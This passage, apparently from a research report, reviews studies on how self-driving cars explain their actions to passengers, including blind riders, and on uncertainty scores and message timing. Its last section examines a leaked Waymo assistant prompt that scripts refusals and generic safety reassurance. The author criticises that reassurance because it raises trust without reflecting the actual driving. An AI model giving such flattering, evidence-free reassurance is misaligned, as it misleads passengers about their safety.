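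A reason is most useful when the passenger can't see the road or the delay is long. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of information in an online study with 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments. Each person watched three videos of a simulated journey. The first version had only sounds, such as ones marking the start and end of the ride. The second added spoken route updates and announcements of what the car was doing, and the third also described sights and the surroundings at the destination. Trust and user experience improved with more information, but the benefit appeared to level off at the second version.

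The first version had no speech, so the study is better evidence for speaking than for any particular number of messages. Even in the fullest version, a sudden stop for a pedestrian triggered only a sound. The voice explained longer disruptions, such as a detour around a closed road and a wait caused by an accident. This division is sensible because a long wait leaves time to check an explanation and gives the passenger more reason to want one.

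All the scripted messages were true, so the study can't show how these passengers would react to mistakes. Some mistakes would matter far more than others. At the destination, the voice said which side of the car was clear to get out on. If that message were false, a blind passenger who acted on it could step into traffic, whereas a misidentified statue wouldn't harm her.

Careful wording can also reduce the number of claims in an explanation. "Slowing down. Pedestrian detected ahead" contains two claims that a program can check against the car's speed and object list. Replacing the full stop with "because" adds a causal claim that is much harder to check. Most passengers will infer the cause anyway, so leaving out "because" improves the accuracy of the message more than the accuracy of their beliefs.

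A caption can mention a pedestrian whom the driving software has missed, which is a dangerous error. A picture of the detected object avoids this error, but only if it comes from the software's own detections. *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Google Design's interview with Waymo's head of user-experience research from the early months of the company's paid service, describes such a display. The display drew pedestrians and cyclists from the car's lidar points, so passengers could see their arms and legs move, and underlined the two groups in different colours to show that the car could tell them apart.

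The designers also tried showing other vehicles as lidar points. Because the laser reflects only from the sides facing the car, those vehicles looked half-finished, and the team worried that riders would doubt the car's perception. They replaced the points with flat blue rectangles, which was reasonable because the missing sides were a normal effect of the viewing angle. But a rectangle looks the same when the software's estimate of a vehicle's size or position is uncertain, so this design can also hide real weaknesses in perception from riders.

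Some cues on a screen may be unrelated to what the car is detecting at that moment. Fortune (2017) described a Waymo display whose view swung left before a right turn, imitating a human driver looking for oncoming traffic. The car's sensors cover all directions at once, so the swing is not evidence that the car has checked for traffic.

Displaying a detected object also does not show passengers what the planner is doing. In the CW-Net incident with the cyclist, a picture of him would have been accurate even though the planner was not handling cyclists.

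### Doubt and quality scores

Showing uncertainty can raise or lower trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* contrasts a simple human-like symbol that increased trust and situation awareness with abstract bars that made people trust the automation less and take control sooner. Whether either effect is desirable depends on the situation. Lower trust and an earlier takeover are useful when the car is about to fail and the person inside can take control, which a passenger can't do.

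Expressions of doubt are informative only if the car adds them more often to wrong explanations than to correct ones. Suppose ten of 100 explanations are wrong, and the car adds "possibly" to 20 of them, including eight of the wrong ones. Then 40% of the doubtful explanations are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. If the car added "possibly" at random, about 10% of both groups would be wrong, and passengers would learn nothing from the word. Alpamayo R1 sounded no less certain when its images were degraded, so a designer needs a measure of doubt that is separate from the model's wording.

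He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested two such measures for people who can't see the image that a VLM is describing. The first, visual fidelity, splits an explanation into details and asks another VLM whether each one is in the image:

visual fidelity = details confirmed / details checked

The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer more strongly than the alternatives. A program masks the possible answers in the explanation and estimates the probability P that the remaining text supports each one:

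contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P over all answers

In one example, a VLM answered that a photo showed noon, when it actually showed afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. The checking model confirmed half of the visual details in the explanation, for a fidelity of 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so contrastiveness was 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is a clear warning that the explanation is unreliable, even though it sounds convincing.

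In the user study, participants judged whether a VLM's answer was correct without seeing the image. For each of two sets of 100 questions, 30 participants made a total of 300 judgements with each version of the display. On questions about everyday photos, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone. The share of wrong answers that people believed fell by 15.4 points, and the share of correct answers that they rejected fell by 5.3 points. These figures exclude "unsure" responses, though "unsure" may be the most sensible answer for someone who can't see the image.

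People did about equally well whether the screen labelled a score as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or confidence. How closely the score tracked the model's accuracy explained roughly 60% of the variation in users' accuracy between versions. Developers should therefore put more effort into testing a confidence score than into naming it.

The scores would need further work before a car could use them, because they separated right answers from wrong ones least well on the questions closest to those a blind passenger might ask. This second set of questions came from blind and low-vision people who had photographed things with their phones. Correct answers scored only 0.056 higher than wrong ones on average, compared with 0.301 for the everyday photos, and GPT-4o's correct answers scored lower than its wrong ones. The scores still helped participants, and He and colleagues blame these results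 mainly on answer keys that marked valid answers wrong.

Both scores can also be high when the explanation gives the wrong cause. Suppose the car slows for the lower speed limit while the woman is crossing, and the explanation mentions only her. Visual fidelity would be high because she is in the image. Contrastiveness would also be high, because the program calculates it from the text, and leaving out the speed limit sign, the true reason for slowing, raises that score.

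A passenger also has little use for a spoken percentage during a three-second stop. The program could instead use the score to decide what to say, giving the reason when the score is high and only the action when it is low. For future research, He and colleagues suggest a similar system that learns when to show or suppress explanations.

### Correcting an earlier statement

Some evidence on corrections comes from research on robots. In the online study for *REX* (2024), people trusted a robot more when it repaired a failure and explained what it had done than when it did nothing. The repair itself may account for most of that difference, and the explanation for little of it. A car that withdraws its statement about a dog corrects only the passenger's belief.

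*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations after a robot's mistake. In one study with repeated mistakes, none of these fully restored trust. In another, where people navigated with a robot, the explanation that blamed outside factors repaired trust best. A developer who therefore blamed glare for every false detection would be giving passengers another invented reason, so a correction should mention glare only if the camera log shows it.

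Corrections also depend on the car detecting its own mistake, which it can do when an object that looked like a child at 40 metres turns out to be a litter bin at 15. Whether the passenger needs to know depends on what she might do because of the false belief. If the car has told her that the left side is clear for getting out and a cyclist then appears, it should interrupt her at once with "Wait, a cyclist is approaching on the left." If it called another car a van two streets ago, a correction would not be worth her attention.

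### When an in-car agent should speak

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested message timing with 41 people who wore virtual-reality headsets in the passenger seat of a simulated car. Under one policy, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. Under the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. The researchers fixed these choices in advance rather than using a model to make them. Each participant experienced six kinds of event under both policies and rated each one from 1 to 7.

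Each pair in the table gives the average rating when the voice always spoke immediately, then the average under the selective policy. Lower interruption ratings are better.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks, watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
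| Mild slowdown, watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |
| Later arrival time, phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off, watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |

Over all six events, the selective policy lowered the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14 and raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71, entirely because of the three silent events. This was almost inevitable, since those events had no message that could be useful. Average trust barely differed, at 4.95 and 4.96, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

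Delaying messages worked better than withholding them. The delay made the messages about arrival time and drop-off less disruptive and more appropriate, with no significant loss of usefulness. It would also give slower checks time to finish, such as the lane-aware monitor with DeepSeek, which would finish well within 20 seconds.

However, delay works only for information that will still be true later. The car travels 200 metres in 20 seconds at 36 km/h, so "a pedestrian is crossing" would describe a street the passenger has already left. The program would have to change the sentence to "I slowed down for a pedestrian earlier" or drop it.

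In the table, the case for silence is weakest at the pedestrian crossing. Passengers were watching the road and could see the pedestrian, yet they rated silence no more appropriate than speech. One participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." That is a good reason to acknowledge the pedestrian, provided the message comes from the driving software's own data.

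Hamid and colleagues also found that people who had trusted automated vehicles before the study were much more comfortable with the selective policy. The correlation between prior trust and the change in appropriateness was 0.79. The average change was 0.59 points and, judging from the reported effect size, its standard deviation was about 1.55. For someone whose prior trust was z standard deviations above average, a straight-line estimate gives

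expected change = 0.59 + 0.79 × 1.55 × z

People whose prior trust is below about 2.8 out of 7 (z ≈ −0.48) would tend to prefer the voice that always spoke. A setting that lets passengers choose would therefore be better than one policy for everyone, and the safest default for a first ride is probably to acknowledge important events briefly.

The results for individual events call for some caution. For the emergency vehicle, both policies played the same recording at the same moment, yet people rated it half a point more interrupting under the selective policy. Expectations set by the quieter ride, or chance, can evidently shift a rating by that much. Each event was also paired with only one activity and one selective choice, so the study can't separate the effect of silence from that of the event. The participants were 19 to 30 years old, and every message was true. Kaufman and colleagues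 found that wrong explanations lower confidence even in good driving, so there is more reason to keep a voice silent if it sometimes makes errors than there was in this experiment.

### What other vehicles show

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, describes a display of the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and cyclists. A manual page for another Tesla model adds a blue line for the driving path. Together, these show a supervising driver what the car has detected and its planned path, without showing how the two are related. She can notice that a pedestrian is missing from the display, but can't tell which object made the car slow.

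The Chinese carmaker Li Auto offers something closer to an explanation. *Li Auto rolls out OTA 7.0 system update*, an article by Gabriella in the trade outlet Gasgoo, reports that the January 2025 update lets users watch the AI's decision-making process on the central screen in real time. The article presents this as a way to increase trust in places such as bus lanes with restricted hours, T-junctions and school zones. The update combines an end-to-end driving system with a vision-language model (VLM), so it matters which of the two supplies the display. If the VLM interprets the scene while the other network chooses the path, the screen could show a sensible decision process that did not produce the manoeuvre.

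XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, has removed language-based reasoning from its VLA 2.0 system, which goes directly from vision to action to reduce delay (CleanTechnica, 2026). Any spoken reason would therefore have to come from a template or a separate model, with the errors those designs allow. This could affect other makers' cars too, since XPENG (2026) named Volkswagen as the system's first customer and plans to begin global deliveries in 2027.

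What these companies choose to display does not settle what UK, EU, UN or US rules may require them to tell users.

### Waymo's silent assistant

Waymo shows passengers information about the driving on a screen but keeps its voice assistant from discussing it. In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong found a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model, in the code of Waymo's app. The prompt was for an unreleased assistant based on Google's Gemini, and Wong published it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. A Waymo spokesperson responded that the company was always experimenting with features, some of which might never reach riders.

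The prompt ran to more than 1,200 lines. It prohibited the assistant from explaining, confirming, denying, commenting on or speculating about the car's real-time actions. If a passenger asked about a driving mistake, the assistant had to decline politely and then make a general statement about safety, such as "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." ("Waymo Driver" is the company's name for its driving system.) If a passenger complained about a ride, the assistant also had to direct them to the feedback form in the app.

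The assistant had a separate script for nervous passengers. If one said "That seems close", it was to acknowledge the feeling, then assure the passenger that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees.

The released assistant may have different instructions, and at least one function has changed. The assistant in the prompt could not stop the car and had to refer passengers to a button, but Waymo now lets them request a pullover by voice. The released assistant is still separate from the driving system and has no real-time driving data.

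An assistant with no driving data should refuse to explain a stop, because it could only guess. A guess such as "We probably stopped for a pedestrian" would sound as though it came from the car. The prompt likewise told the assistant not to invent an answer when trip data was missing. Refusing also protects passengers from the worst kind of false reason, one that makes a real driving error sound like a sensible decision.

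The reassurance is harder to defend. The assistant would give the same reply whether the car had passed a cyclist at a distance of two metres or 20 centimetres, so the reply isn't evidence of whether the pass was safe. If it calms the passenger anyway, her trust has risen for reasons unrelated to the driving. A worried passenger is also likely to take "sees all around the vehicle" to mean that the car has detected the cyclist beside her, when the phrase only describes what the sensors cover. The promise to keep a safe distance from everything the car sees does not cover a cyclist it has missed.

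Saying nothing can also harm passengers. A passenger who asks why the car has stopped on a railway crossing needs to know whether to wait, request a pullover or call for help. A refusal to answer gives her no information to base that choice on, and general reassurance may persuade her to wait when she shouldn't.

A better reply would admit the limitation and direct her to a source that has the data: "I can't access driving data. The screen shows what the car has detected, and you can call support from there." The prompt listed a 3D view of the car's perception and a button for calling support among the screen's functions. But its scripts for driving questions and for nervous passengers, as Wong reproduces them, didn't mention the 3D view. Waymo promotes this view to riders as a way to follow what the Waymo Driver detects.

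Passengers can find some answers on the screen that the assistant can't give. In the early service described by Google Design, they could read at the bottom of the screen why the car had stopped, for example to let pedestrians clear the junction before a turn. The designers reserved sound for moments that needed an explanation, such as sudden braking for something the passenger could not see. Similarly, participants in the timing study wanted brief acknowledgement of important events and quiet the rest of the time. Calm Mode, a newer option in Waymo's Ojai vehicles, dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information. It suits a passenger who wants quiet, but the display should return when she asks about the driving.

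A blind passenger cannot read explanations on a screen. Waymo could instead have the assistant read the driving system's status messages aloud, word for word, and add nothing. The assistant would repeat any perception errors in those messages, but it could not invent reasons. Data could flow only from the driving system to the assistant, so the assistant would still have no influence on the driving. When there was no status message, it would answer, "I don't know why the car has stopped. Would you like me to call support?"
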